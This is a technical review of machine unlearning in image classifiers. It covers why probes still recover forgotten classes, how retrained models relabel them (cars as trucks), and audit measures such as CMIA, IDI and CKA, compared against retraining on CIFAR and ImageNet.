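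Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse*, found that networks with looser training classes transferred better, but only up to a point. They trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-100 with different amounts of data augmentation (random changes to the training pictures) and adversarial training (training on pictures altered to mislead the network), then tested the frozen features on CIFAR-10. Their measure of collapse compares the spread within classes with the spread between class centres, so lower values mean more collapse. Networks with higher values transferred better up to a value of about 1, but the pattern did not hold beyond that. In another experiment, the pattern held past 2.

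Looser classes can only help up to a point, because an untrained network has very loose classes and poor features. Li and colleagues suggest that a single ratio mixes the variety within classes with the distance between them. A network can have loose classes because it has preserved useful detail or because it can't tell the classes apart.

They also measured collapse on the new datasets, where more collapse went with better accuracy. This doesn't contradict the results on training classes. A tight cluster of training pictures may just mean that the network has discarded detail, whereas a tight cluster of new pictures shows that the features suit the new class, which is almost the same as saying that they transfer well.

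### Why accurate networks can still be easier to probe

These results seem to conflict with Cai and colleagues' finding that probes recover more of a forgotten class when the network is more accurate. If high accuracy came from tight classes, and tight classes transferred badly, the most accurate networks would be the hardest to probe.

However, Cai and colleagues compared networks across datasets and architectures, where large differences in accuracy can reflect how well the features capture image content. The loss-function study used a single dataset and architecture, and networks trained with different losses differed in accuracy by less than one point. A network can make a gain that small by clustering each class more tightly, but it can also become more accurate in other ways. In the same study, data augmentation improved accuracy with little change in class separation.

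The damage from collapse also depends on how fine a distinction the new class requires. Replacing softmax cross-entropy with cosine softmax lowered results by 23.6 points on car models but only 2.5 points on CIFAR-10. Telling car models apart requires finer distinctions than ImageNet's car classes do, whereas the CIFAR-10 classes are about as broad as the training classes, or broader. Most forgotten classes are also about as broad as the retained ones, so the damage should be small for them and large for the few that differ from a retained class only in some detail.

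The effect of training time is harder to explain. Cai and colleagues saw recovery rise as retraining went on, while neural collapse is supposed to tighten the classes late in training. But with softmax cross-entropy on ImageNet, class separation peaked early and then fell, so longer training doesn't always tighten the classes. On Mini-ImageNet, though, Galanti and colleagues saw accuracy on new classes peak shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and then decline slightly, while V on those classes rose.

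Together, the studies suggest that a network first has to learn to separate the classes it is trained on, which also helps it separate the missing ones. They also suggest that making each retained class's cluster tighter after that can undo some of the benefit. None of the studies varied class separation in retrained networks and measured the recovery of a forgotten class, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

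### Directions the head ignores

A missing class can also differ from the retained ones in a way that has no effect on the network's own output. If a change in φ(x) is at right angles to every row of W, all the scores stay the same. Let P be the projection that keeps only the directions spanned by the rows of W. Then

WPφ(x) = Wφ(x)

A head with nine rows can use at most nine of the 512 dimensions, while a probe can also use the 503 or more that the head ignores.

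Suppose the first two features place frogs and toads at the same corner of the triangle, and a third feature, which the head ignores, is 0 for frogs and 1 for toads. The head gives both animals identical scores and classifies both as frogs, but a probe can still separate them perfectly by checking whether the third feature is above 0.5.

Such differences can survive because training puts little direct pressure on them. With softmax cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss with respect to the feature vector is

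Wᵀ(p − y)

where p holds the predicted probabilities, and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. This is a weighted sum of the rows of W, so the loss pushes a feature vector only along directions that the head uses at that moment. Features in the other directions can still change, because the layers below share their weights and because weight decay (a penalty on large weights) tends to shrink them. The rows of W also move during training, so a direction that the head ignores at the end may have mattered earlier.

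An experiment by Cai and colleagues shows that probes can exploit these directions. Their method moves an original model's features for pictures of the forgotten classes so that they resemble the features of retained classes. It first replaces every feature vector φ(x) with Pφ(x), which removes the ignored directions. When the researchers skipped this step, probes recovered the forgotten classes. When they removed the ignored directions only from the features they moved, a linear detector could find those features, presumably because all the others still had components in those directions.

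The experiment used models that had trained on the forgotten classes, so it doesn't show how much the ignored directions contribute after retraining. In the example above, airplanes were separate within the plane that the head uses. One could measure how much each part contributes by probing a retrained network twice, once with Pφ(x) and once with the remainder, φ(x) − Pφ(x). If most of the recovery came from Pφ(x), the forgotten classes would be mainly new combinations of attributes that the head already uses. If most came from the remainder, they would depend more on detail that isn't needed to tell the retained classes apart.

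The loss-function study hints that detail beyond what the head uses matters for transfer. On average, 92.8% of the values in a ResNet-50's feature vector were non-zero with softmax cross-entropy, compared with fewer than 25% with cosine softmax or squared error, two losses whose features transferred badly. A feature vector with mostly zeros has less room for such detail, although the number of non-zero values is only a rough guide to what the head ignores.

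## What the retrained model predicts for the forgotten class

Because of the gradient of the loss, a retrained network's own head almost never predicts the forgotten class, even if the head still has a row for that class.

### A score that training only lowers

Let z_k be the head's score for class k. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), and the cross-entropy loss L is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. Its derivative with respect to a score is

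∂L/∂z_k = p_k − y_k

where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. No picture in the retain set carries the forgotten label f, so y_f is always 0 and the derivative is simply p_f. This is positive, so gradient descent pushes z_f down on every training picture. In a ten-class network that starts with roughly equal probabilities, the push is about 0.1 per picture. Once p_f has fallen to 0.001, the push is a hundred times weaker.

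The forgotten pictures take no part in this, but their score for f drops too. A training step on picture x with learning rate η changes the forgotten class's row to

w_f − η p_f φ(x)

A ResNet's features are never negative, because its last layers set negative values to zero and then average the results. No training step can therefore raise any weight in the row for f, or the offset b_f. If the head starts with all zeros, the score for f never rises above zero on any picture. The derivatives p_k − y_k sum to zero over the classes, so the average of all the scores stays at zero. At least one retained class must therefore score zero or more, so the forgotten class can at best tie for the highest score.

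This holds wherever φ puts the forgotten pictures, and however φ changes during training. The argument is approximate for real heads, which start with small random weights instead of zeros, but training soon outweighs the starting values. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) reports that retrained ResNet-18 and vision transformer models had exactly 0% accuracy on the forgotten class in every run, for both rockets and mushrooms from CIFAR-100. The head is also the main cause of low accuracy on the forgotten class after many approximate unlearning methods. Gao and colleagues found that, after these methods, the head's row for the forgotten class no longer pointed towards the class centre.

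### Cars become trucks

The retrained network's head still gives every image of the forgotten class some label. *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram, 2025) retrained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 without each class in turn and recorded how they labelled the missing class. Most of the labels were from a few similar classes. For example, a network retrained without automobiles labelled most of them as trucks.

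One might try to work out these predictions from the original model by deleting the forgotten class's probability and rescaling the rest:

p̃(y|x) = p(y|x) / (1 − p(f|x))

Suppose the original model gives a picture of a car probabilities of 0.90 for automobile, 0.04 for truck, 0.03 for ship and 0.03 for frog. Removing automobile and rescaling the other three gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that retrained models give the most similar classes much higher probabilities than this rescaling does.

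The derivative above suggests why. While the original model was learning automobiles, each automobile picture pushed the truck score down in proportion to p_truck, so the most probable wrong class was pushed down the most. The retrained model never had this training, so the original model's remaining truck probability underestimates what a network without the automobile class would predict.

To correct for this, the researchers tilt the rescaled probabilities towards similar classes:

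q(y|x) ∝ p̃(y|x) · exp(β s_y)

Here s_y measures how similar class y is to the forgotten class, based on the angle between their rows in the original head, and β sets the strength of the tilt. If the tilt multiplies the truck probability in the example by six and leaves the others unchanged, the probabilities after rescaling are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The researchers prove that, among all distributions over the retained classes with a given average similarity to f, the tilted distribution is closest to the original model's in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. Their method, TREW, fine-tunes the original model towards these probabilities on the forgotten pictures.

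### An attack based on the nearest class

An unlearned model that scores 0% on automobiles but doesn't treat them as trucks differs from a retrained one, and an outsider may be able to notice. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues built a test on this, the Class Membership Inference Attack (CMIA):

1. Take a retrained model's score for one retained class, say truck, on test pictures of all the retained classes. Fit a classifier that uses this single number to tell trucks from everything else.
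2. Apply the classifier to test pictures of the forgotten class and record the share it accepts as trucks.
3. Repeat for every retained class, average over three retrained models, and choose the class with the highest share as the nearest neighbour.
4. Fit the same kind of classifier to the unlearned model's scores for that neighbour, and compare the shares.

The table gives the percentage of forgotten pictures accepted as the nearest class for several methods. Fine-tuning continues training on only the retained classes, and random labelling trains on forgotten pictures with wrong labels. SVD removes activation directions that distinguish the forgotten class, and SalUn changes only the weights it identifies as most relevant to the forget set.

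| Forgotten class → nearest class | Retrained | TREW | Fine-tuning | SVD | Random labels | SalUn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 8 → 3 | 74.61 | 71.25 | 58.67 | 49.56 | 46.11 | 7.39 |
| CIFAR-10, automobile → truck | 90.10 | 83.63 | 76.65 | 52.23 | 35.18 | 6.51 |
| CIFAR-100, beaver → shrew | 74.87 | 71.42 | 56.76 | 39.18 | 11.08 | 6.53 |

The retrained figures have standard deviations of only 1.0 to 1.6 points, and the researchers found that a single retrained model is enough for the attack. The attack also worked when the attacker had only separate data, with the original model trained on one half of CIFAR-10 and the attacker's retrained model on the other. The share of automobiles accepted as trucks was 83.1% for the retrained model and 2.11% for SalUn.

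The more a method interferes with the forgotten pictures, the less natural its errors tend to be. Random labelling pushes automobiles towards frogs as often as towards trucks. Plain fine-tuning, which doesn't use the forgotten pictures at all, comes closest to retraining among the older methods, but its retained-class accuracy on CIFAR-10 is lower, at 85.60% compared with 94.83% after retraining. The dissertation *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) attributes the failures to methods that control only the forgotten class's probability and ignore how the remaining probability is distributed.

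The truck test depends only on the truck score, so a picture can pass even if the network scores another class higher. These percentages are therefore not shares of predictions. Retrained models average 95.27% over all ten CIFAR-10 classes, which is higher than their result for automobiles, although few of the classes have a neighbour as close as the truck is to the automobile. This suggests that the cut-off is probably quite loose.

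A model can also match the retrained model on this test and still be distinguishable from it. TREW comes within seven points of retraining in each row of the table. But U-LiRA, an attack that learns from examples to tell the outputs of unlearned models from those of retrained ones, had 71.12% accuracy against TREW, where guessing would give 50%.

### Do automobiles merge with trucks?

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also plotted the retrained network's features with t-SNE, a method that maps high-dimensional data to two dimensions and is designed to keep nearby points together. Automobiles and trucks formed one mixed cluster. They describe the forgotten class as collapsing into its neighbour, which seems to contradict the probe results.

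Both can be true because a t-SNE plot has two dimensions and ResNet-18's features have 512, so classes that overlap in the plot may still be separable by a flat boundary in the full space. As calculated earlier, Gao and colleagues' probe must have recognised at least about 64% of automobiles, which would be impossible if automobile and truck features were fully mixed. The plot is better evidence that the two classes are neighbours than that they are mixed, which also fits the low nearest-centre accuracy on forgotten classes.

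### Short feature vectors

On another view, forgotten pictures are out-of-distribution inputs, unlike anything in the training data. Their feature vectors should then be short, because few of the network's detectors respond to them. Shortening a feature vector makes the network less certain. If the offsets are equal, multiplying φ(x) by t multiplies every difference between two scores by t. Suppose truck beats ship by 4 points, which makes truck e⁴, or about 55, times as likely. With a vector a quarter as long, the lead is 1 point and truck is about 2.7 times as likely. At length zero, all classes are equally likely.

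Jung, Jung and colleagues (2025) turn this into an unlearning method in *One-Point Contraction*. They shrink the features of forgotten pictures to the origin and prove that this is equivalent to making the predictions as uncertain as possible. The network then treats the forgotten pictures as out-of-distribution. They say that erasing the class as thoroughly as possible matters more to them than imitating a retrained model.

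A retrained network can produce a long vector for the forgotten class. In the earlier example with wings and wheels, the vector for airplanes is twice as long as any retained class's vector if the network represents the two attributes separately, but has length zero if the network has one detector for each whole class.

The truck results suggest that the feature vectors of automobiles, at least, are not very short. If they were, automobiles' truck scores would all be close to the offset b_truck, far below the scores of real trucks. The CMIA classifier should then reject most automobiles, but it accepts 90% of them. Automobiles could still have somewhat shorter vectors than trucks, since shortening a vector lowers the network's confidence without changing which class scores highest.

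Even very uncertain predictions would reveal little about the features. If the forgotten pictures' vectors shrink to a hundredth of their length but keep their directions, the head's probabilities become almost equal, but a new classifier can compensate with larger weights. Jung and colleagues tested 14 unlearning methods on CIFAR-10 and SVHN by fitting a linear map from each unlearned model's features back to the original model's. Although they fitted the map without any forgotten pictures, it restored accuracy on the forgotten class to within 5–15% of the original.

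### Forgetting part of a class

Output accuracy behaves differently when the forgotten class's label remains in use. Researchers often train a network on CIFAR-100's 20 groups instead of its 100 classes, so that "people", for example, is one label for babies, boys, girls, men and women. They then make the network forget a single subclass, such as babies. The head still has a row for "people", which is trained on the four remaining subclasses.

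In *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues retrained networks without one of five subclasses at a time. Foster and colleagues repeated two of the cases. The table gives the percentage of pictures from the forgotten subclass that the retrained network still assigned to the correct group.

| Forgotten subclass | Group | ResNet-18, Chundawat | Transformer, Chundawat | ResNet-18, Foster | Transformer, Foster |
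|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket | vehicles 2 | 3 | 9 | 10.74 | 22.26 |
| Mushroom | fruit and vegetables | 4 | 4 | – | – |
| Lamp | electrical devices | 14 | 13 | – | – |
| Baby | people | 82 | 92 | – | – |
| Sea | natural scenes | 83 | 85 | 91.47 | 95.12 |

Across both papers, the original networks assigned the correct group to between 77% and 99% of the pictures of each subclass, so the low figures don't come from subclasses that are inherently hard to classify. A retrained network classifies a forgotten picture correctly if the picture's features fall on its group's side of the boundary. Babies look more like other people than like anything else in the dataset, and pictures of the sea share a horizon and open sky with those of plains and clouds. The rocket's group contains lawn mowers, streetcars, tanks and tractors. A rocket, tall and thin against the sky, has little in common with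 these and may look more like a skyscraper, which belongs to a different group. A mushroom also shares few colours and shapes with the apples, oranges, pears and peppers in its group.

The two papers' results on rockets differ by 8 to 13 points. Chundawat and colleagues started from pretrained weights and trained for only five epochs, while Foster and colleagues trained until accuracy stopped improving. Results for Foster and colleagues' transformer also varied between runs, by about eight points on rockets and less than one on the sea. Both differences on rockets are much smaller than the gap of more than 70 points between the two subclasses.

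Because of such cases, Chundawat and colleagues argue that unlearning shouldn't aim for the lowest possible accuracy on the forget set. If a network forgets Boeing aircraft but still knows other airplanes, it should still classify a Boeing as an airplane. If it classifies every Boeing as a mushroom, an observer can tell that someone tried to hide something. Foster and colleagues found errors of this kind on the sea pictures, where a method that trains on random labels cut the transformer's accuracy to 21.42%, compared with 95.12% for the retrained model.

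The retrained networks were often confident about the sea, too. Foster and colleagues used a membership inference attack, which predicts from a model's outputs whether a picture was in its training data. It classified 52% of the sea pictures as training data for the retrained ResNet-18, although the network had trained on none of them. For rockets, the figure was about 4%.

High accuracy on a forgotten subclass shows only that its features lie near those of its group, not whether a probe could tell the sea from the clouds. Low accuracy doesn't measure separability either. Chundawat and colleagues' pretrained transformer put only 9% of rockets in the correct group, but a probe on Gao and colleagues' pretrained transformers recovered nearly all of the original accuracy on forgotten CIFAR-100 classes. Rockets are therefore probably easy to separate in such a network, even though its head misclassifies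 most of them.

Output accuracy can change with the choice of labels alone. A network retrained on 99 CIFAR-100 classes, without the sea, scores 0% on sea pictures. If we instead score its answers by group, every sea picture it calls a cloud, forest, mountain or plain counts as correct, and accuracy could be high. The weights and feature vectors are the same in both cases, so the 0% results from how the head and the labels divide up the classes and is only weak evidence about what the features encode.

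## Comparing unlearned models with a retrained one

A probe accuracy of 77% on a missing class, here ships, counts as a failure if the goal was to stop anyone from recognising ships with the network's features. It does not if the goal was to undo the effect of training on pictures of ships, because a network that never trained on them meets that goal whatever its probe accuracy.

### Untraining and unlearning

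Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers use the word "unlearning" for two different goals. They propose to call one of them untraining, which means removing the influence of the particular examples in the forget set. They keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, of which the forget set may contain only a few examples. If S is the forget set and S_full is every training example of the concept, the targets are

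untraining: a model like A(D without S)

unlearning: a model like A(D without S_full)

A dataset of simple shapes illustrates the difference between untraining and unlearning. The forget set holds one star and two circles, and the remaining data still include several circles but fewer stars. After untraining, the model gets the star wrong but still gets the two circles right, because it can learn about circles from the circles that remain. After unlearning "circle or star", it gets every circle and star wrong.

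Untraining suits privacy requests and the removal of mislabelled examples, outdated examples or particular copyrighted sentences that a language model can reproduce. Unlearning is needed to remove dangerous knowledge, an artist's style or a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave), because in practice nobody can list every example that taught the model the behaviour. Methods built for one goal can fail at the other. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data in which methods designed for a complete list of the corrupted examples failed badly when researchers had found only some of them.

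Untraining may require no change to the model. If the forget set contains only typical pictures that the model would classify correctly even if it had not trained on them, the original model is already close to a retrained one. Unlearning the concept those pictures represent would require a large change.

In class unlearning, the forget set contains every training example of the class, so S and S_full are the same and both goals lead to the same retrained model. Neither goal requires reducing a probe's accuracy to chance. That would be class removal, which is closer to what Triantafillou and colleagues call concept erasure. Concept erasure methods may try to hide a concept from a chosen family of classifiers, such as linear ones, and needn't match a retrained model.

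Under the definition Triantafillou and colleagues use, the target for unlearning dangerous knowledge is a model that never trained on any example of it. But if the rest of the training data supplies features that make the knowledge easy to relearn, a model could match this target and still be dangerous. The researchers set aside part of this problem, the removal of general abilities such as edge detection. Such an ability may come from so many examples that there is no natural subset to leave out, and they say that removing it may require a different definition.

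### The retrained model as zero point

For influence removal, the target for a probe is its accuracy on the retrained model, not chance. The influence of a class is the difference between training with it and training without it. In the CIFAR-10 networks of Gao and colleagues, a probe recognised 94.02% of the forgotten class's test pictures before forgetting and 77.35% after retraining. Training on the class therefore accounts for only 16.67 points. If an unlearned model has probe accuracy u, the share of this influence that remains is

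share left = (u − 77.35) / (94.02 − 77.35)

This is 1 for the original model and 0 for the retrained one. The table shows it for six unlearning methods with one forgotten class. NegGrad+ changes the weights to raise the loss on forgotten pictures and lower it on retained ones. SCRUB trains a copy of the network to match the original's outputs on retained pictures and differ from them on forgotten ones. Accuracies are in percent, and the figures over all classes weight each class equally.

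| Model | Own head, retained classes | Probe, forgotten class | Share left | Probe, all classes | Nearest centre, forgotten class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98 | 94.02 | 1 | 94.0 | 93.99 |
| SalUn | 93.19 | 92.57 | 0.91 | 93.0 | 93.70 |
| Random labels | 92.93 | 92.49 | 0.91 | 92.6 | 80.25 |
| Fine-tuning | 94.26 | 89.71 | 0.74 | 93.5 | 89.63 |
| Retrained | 94.74 | 77.35 | 0 | 89.2 | 47.06 |
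| SCRUB | 91.37 | 74.79 | −0.15 | 90.0 | 55.30 |
| NegGrad+ | 92.85 | 67.09 | −0.62 | 89.6 | 52.00 |
| SVD | 92.02 | 61.80 | −0.93 | 87.6 | 34.54 |

With their own heads, the SalUn and random-label networks recognise none of the forgotten pictures, yet a probe on their features recognises about 91% of them. That is about 15 points more than a probe on the retrained network's features recognises. Measured against the 10% expected from guessing, the excess would seem to be more than 80 points, but most of that also appears in the retrained network.

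NegGrad+ and SVD score 10 and 16 points below the retrained network. For NegGrad+, the gap may only reflect the position of the probe's decision boundary, because the NegGrad+ network scores slightly above the retrained one over all classes, and the nearest-centre rule correctly classifies more of its pictures from the forgotten class (52.00% against 47.06%). SVD scores below the retrained network on all these measures.

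The order also changes between settings. With three forgotten CIFAR-10 classes, the probe recognises 73.91% of the forgotten pictures after NegGrad+ and 83.58% after SVD, compared with 67.33% after retraining. SVD had hardly worked in this setting, since the network's own head still recognised 57% of those pictures. With one forgotten CIFAR-100 class, the probe recognised more of the class after retraining than before. The class's influence would therefore be negative, and the share of it left after unlearning would be meaningless.

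Averages can also hide differences between classes, so Dehghani and colleagues compare each unlearned network with one retrained without the same class. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the forgotten class is recovered while accuracy on the others holds up. On CIFAR-100, SalUn scored 0.08 higher than the matching retrained network for at least one class. Comparing only the highest score for any class would make SalUn look safer than retraining, because that score was 0.68 after SalUn and 0.86 after retraining.

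### Below the retrained level

Encoding less of the class than the retrained model does is progress if the goal is to remove the class, and Gao and colleagues describe it as outperforming retraining, but it is an error if the goal is to remove the data's influence. The formal definition of approximate unlearning has two inequalities, so a model can fail by encoding too little of the class as well as too much. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024) call encoding too little "over-unlearning" in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*.

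Probe accuracy below that of a retrained network could also reveal the deletion. If a probe recognises 77% of ships from the features of a network trained without them, but only 62% from those of the model being audited, the auditor has reason to suspect that someone deliberately removed information about ships. This applies the idea behind the truck test for automobiles to features instead of outputs. The auditor would need access to the features, labelled pictures of ships, and a gap larger than the normal variation among retrained networks.

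Low probe accuracy can also be a sign of damage. After SVD, the network's own head was about two points less accurate on the retained classes than the original network's, and the nearest-centre rule recognised 90.11% of retained-class pictures, compared with 93.31% after retraining. Some of the fall on the forgotten class may therefore come from features getting worse for every class. The recovery figure alone can't distinguish this damage from successful removal.

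### Forgetting with the head alone

Many methods leave probe accuracy above the retrained level because they can satisfy their training objective without mixing the forgotten class into the others. Gao and colleagues tracked a network as it was trained with random labels to forget airplanes. The network's own accuracy on airplanes dropped to nearly zero within the first few steps, while probe accuracy stayed almost unchanged to the end. After unlearning, the head's rows for the retained classes still pointed towards their class centres, but its row for the forgotten class did not.

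They also prove that turning the head is enough to stop the network from assigning forgotten pictures to their original class. Their proposition assumes that the original network has fully reached neural collapse, that the class centres stay fixed, and that unlearning uses NegGrad, which raises the loss on forgotten pictures. In the best head, the forgotten class's row then points directly away from that class's centre, and each retained row is a mixture of its own class centre and the forgotten one. Because a forgotten picture's features point in the opposite direction from its own row, some retained class always scores higher.

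In the earlier triangle, frogs are at (0, 1), cars at (−0.87, −0.5) and birds at (0.87, −0.5). Suppose that after forgetting frogs, the head's frog row is −0.8 times the frog centre, and each other row is 0.8 times its own centre plus 0.3 times the frog centre. A frog then scores −0.8 as a frog and −0.1 as a car or a bird, so the head never classifies it as a frog. A car still scores 0.65 as a car, 0.40 as a frog and −0.55 as a bird. The feature vectors have not moved, so a probe can still find every frog.

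Since the proof assumes fixed centres, it shows only that a network can forget this way, not that real methods do. Gao and colleagues therefore ran the same methods on the head alone. With one forgotten CIFAR-10 class, fine-tuning only the head cut accuracy to 0% on that class and kept it at 93.20% on the others. Fine-tuning the whole network left accuracy on the forgotten class at 47.67%. SVD cut it to practically 0% either way, but accuracy on the other classes was higher when only the head changed (93.53% against 92.02%). For most methods and settings, changing the head alone matched full unlearning at the output or did slightly better. Changing only the head leaves the features exactly as they were, so the share left is 1.

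Jeon and colleagues built a head-only method to show how little output tests can detect. They froze the feature extractor and trained the head to copy the original model's outputs, with the forgotten class's score set to minus infinity. This took 6.2 seconds on CIFAR-10. Of the six methods they compared, it came closest to retraining on a membership inference attack and second closest on a measure of the difference between output probabilities. The head copies the rescaled probabilities described earlier. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that these are too low for the classes most similar to the forgotten one, so the truck test might still distinguish this model from a retrained one.

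Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) suggest in *Are We Truly Forgetting?* that unlearning methods end up changing the head because this is much easier than reorganising the features. Gradient measurements by Habbati and colleagues seem to support this. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, they found that about 92% of the squared gradient of the loss on forgotten pictures was in the head and the last two of the four stages.

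Freezing the last stage and the head limited random-label training to the earlier layers, about a quarter of the weights. The network still stopped predicting the class, with at most 4% accuracy on it, but a probe recognised 96.8% of pictures of the class, compared with 98.0% after ordinary SalUn and 91.8% after retraining. Where the weights change therefore can't be the whole explanation. Random-label training penalises only the network's answers, which can change while the features still keep the class separate.

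(The 91.8% for retrained networks is well above the 77.35% of Gao and colleagues, so a retrained level from one paper can't serve as the zero point for another.)

### Mutual information at every layer

A probe normally tests only the last features. Jeon and colleagues compare networks at several depths. Let Y be 1 for a picture of the forgotten class and 0 for any other, and let Z_ℓ be the features at layer ℓ. They estimate the mutual information I(Z_ℓ; Y) as follows:

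1. Freeze the network up to layer ℓ.
2. Replace the later layers with new ones that start from random weights, and add a small output layer.
3. Train the new layers on forgotten and retained pictures to match each picture's features with its value of Y.
4. Take the average logarithm of the score for the correct match divided by the mean score over a batch of pictures. If the features reveal nothing about Y, the best possible value is zero.

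They do this for the unlearned model (u), the original (o) and the retrained one (r), and combine the results into the information difference index:

IDI = Σ_ℓ [I(Z_ℓ^u; Y) − I(Z_ℓ^r; Y)] / Σ_ℓ [I(Z_ℓ^o; Y) − I(Z_ℓ^r; Y)]

The IDI has the same form as the share left, but it uses mutual information summed over layers instead of probe accuracy. Suppose the mutual information estimates at two layers are 0.30 and 0.28 for the original model, 0.26 and 0.16 for the retrained one, and 0.29 and 0.25 for the unlearned one. Summed over the two layers, the unlearned model exceeds the retrained one by 0.03 + 0.09 = 0.12, and the original exceeds it by 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.16. The IDI is therefore 0.12/0.16 = 0.75.

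The estimate is a lower bound on mutual information and is closer to a measure of usable information. For an estimate at an early layer, the new layers make up almost a whole network and can learn the class themselves, so most of the difference between models should appear in the later layers.

The table compares IDI with the share left from the probe results of Gao and colleagues. The CIFAR-10 results use a ResNet-18 with one forgotten class, and the ImageNet results use a ResNet-50 with five. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forgotten pictures.

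| Method | Share left, CIFAR-10 probe | IDI, CIFAR-10 | IDI, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 0.91 | 0.936 | 0.343 |
| Random labels | 0.91 | 0.830 | 1.002 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.74 | 0.671 | 0.102 |
| Gradient ascent | – | 0.334 | 0.328 |
| SCRUB | −0.15 | −0.056 | 0.517 |
| COLA | – | 0.010 | 0.040 |

On CIFAR-10 the two measures agree well, even though the two groups trained their networks and tuned the methods separately. On ImageNet the methods rank quite differently. Fine-tuning removes most of the influence, while SCRUB, which was slightly below retraining on CIFAR-10, leaves about half. A good score on one dataset is therefore weak evidence of how the method will do on another.

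COLA, the researchers' own method, never uses the forgotten pictures. It trains on the retained classes to pull each one into a tighter cluster, which pushes the forgotten pictures into those clusters, and then fine-tunes the whole network. The tighter clustering fits the finding that tighter training classes give features that are less useful for other classes.

Jeon and colleagues got a similar result with a simpler test. They froze the features of each CIFAR-10 network and trained a new head on 2% of the training data, about 1,000 pictures. The new head recognised at most 41% of the forgotten class's test pictures on the retrained network, but more than 82% on networks unlearned with SalUn, random labels or Bad Teacher, another unlearning method.

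An IDI of zero does not guarantee that the unlearned model matches the retrained one at every layer, because the index sums differences over layers and an excess at one can cancel a shortfall at another. The index is also unstable when the original and retrained models barely differ, because its denominator is then close to zero.

### Similarity and transfer on ImageNet

Kim and colleagues measure how closely the features of two networks resemble each other, without training anything new. One can't compare the features number by number, because two networks may compute the same things in a different order. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares which pictures each network treats as similar:

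1. Run the same n pictures through both networks.
2. For each network, make an n-by-n table of the similarity between every two pictures' feature vectors.
3. Shift each table so that every row and column averages zero. Call the results K and L.
4. Compute CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²).

The result is 1 if both networks give the same pattern of similarities and 0 if the patterns are unrelated. Rotating or rescaling a network's features doesn't change it. With a single feature per network, CKA is just the squared correlation. If one network gives a ship, a truck and a frog the values 1, 0 and −1, and another gives them 1, 1 and −2, the CKA is 9/12 = 0.75. (The formula printed in the paper squares each term and would not generally give 1 for a network compared with itself, so the published values presumably come from the standard form.)

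The second test measures how well the features transfer to another dataset. It stores the features of 80% of that dataset's pictures and gives each remaining picture the most common label among its five nearest neighbours. If unlearning works, the unlearned network's accuracy should match the retrained network's.

Kim and colleagues removed 100 randomly chosen classes from a ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a much larger test than removing one CIFAR-10 class. The table gives output accuracy on ImageNet test pictures and feature results on Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects. Pseudo-labelling trains the model to label each forgotten picture as the retained class to which the original model gave the highest probability. DUCK moves the picture's features towards the nearest wrong class centre. All values are percentages.

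| Model | Output, forgotten | Output, retained | Nearest neighbours | CKA with retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.1 | 76.5 | 80.3 | 89.8 |
| Retrained | 0.0 | 75.6 | 77.3 | 100.0 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 1.0 | 76.9 | 80.3 | 91.6 |
| DUCK | 0.9 | 74.5 | 79.8 | 90.7 |
| SCRUB | 1.1 | 65.7 | 74.7 | 68.9 |
| SalUn | 9.3 | 19.1 | 38.5 | 9.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.5 | 11.3 | 29.7 | 8.3 |

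Pseudo-labelling and DUCK nearly match retraining at the output. Their features have a CKA similarity of about 91% to the retrained model's, but the original model already scores 89.8% before unlearning. Pseudo-labelling closes only 1.8 of the 10.2 points separating the original from a perfect match. None of the tested methods produced features closer to the retrained model's than to the original's.

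The same problem affects Kim and colleagues' combined feature score, which is CKA multiplied by one minus the gap in nearest-neighbour accuracy. DUCK averages 0.85 across their three datasets, and pseudo-labelling averages 0.84. Kim and colleagues don't report a score for the original model, but it works out to 0.81 from their other figures. Without that baseline, a reader could easily mistake 0.85 for near-complete unlearning.

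SalUn and gradient ascent moved the network's features far from the original model's without bringing them closer to the retrained model's. Accuracy on retained classes collapsed, and nearest-neighbour classification using the features was poor even on other datasets, so both methods had damaged the features. In these experiments, they trained only on the images to be forgotten, with no retained images to preserve the rest of the network.

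Choosing forgotten classes at random makes the test too easy, because similar classes usually stay in the training data and keep the retrained features close to the original ones. Kim and colleagues therefore also removed the ImageNet classes most similar to those in the dataset used for testing, measured by the angle between average feature vectors. For Office-Home, these were the classes that look most like its household objects.

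Retraining then changed the features more, and the change grew as the number of forgotten classes rose from 100 to 300. Pseudo-labelling and DUCK kept their high output scores throughout, but their feature scores fell. In one example, the five nearest neighbours of an Office-Home picture after pseudo-labelling resembled those from the original network, while those from the retrained network were different.

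### Objections to the retrained standard

One objection is that training on different data can produce the same model. Bourtoule and colleagues noted this early on, and Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) based a wider criticism on it in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. Suppose a "model" is the average of its training data. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 average to 2, and so do 1 and 3. If someone asks for the 2 to be deleted, the old model is already identical to the retrained one before anyone does anything. Thudi and colleagues conclude that closeness to a retrained model can't prove that someone has removed data, and that an auditor has to check the procedure that produced the model.

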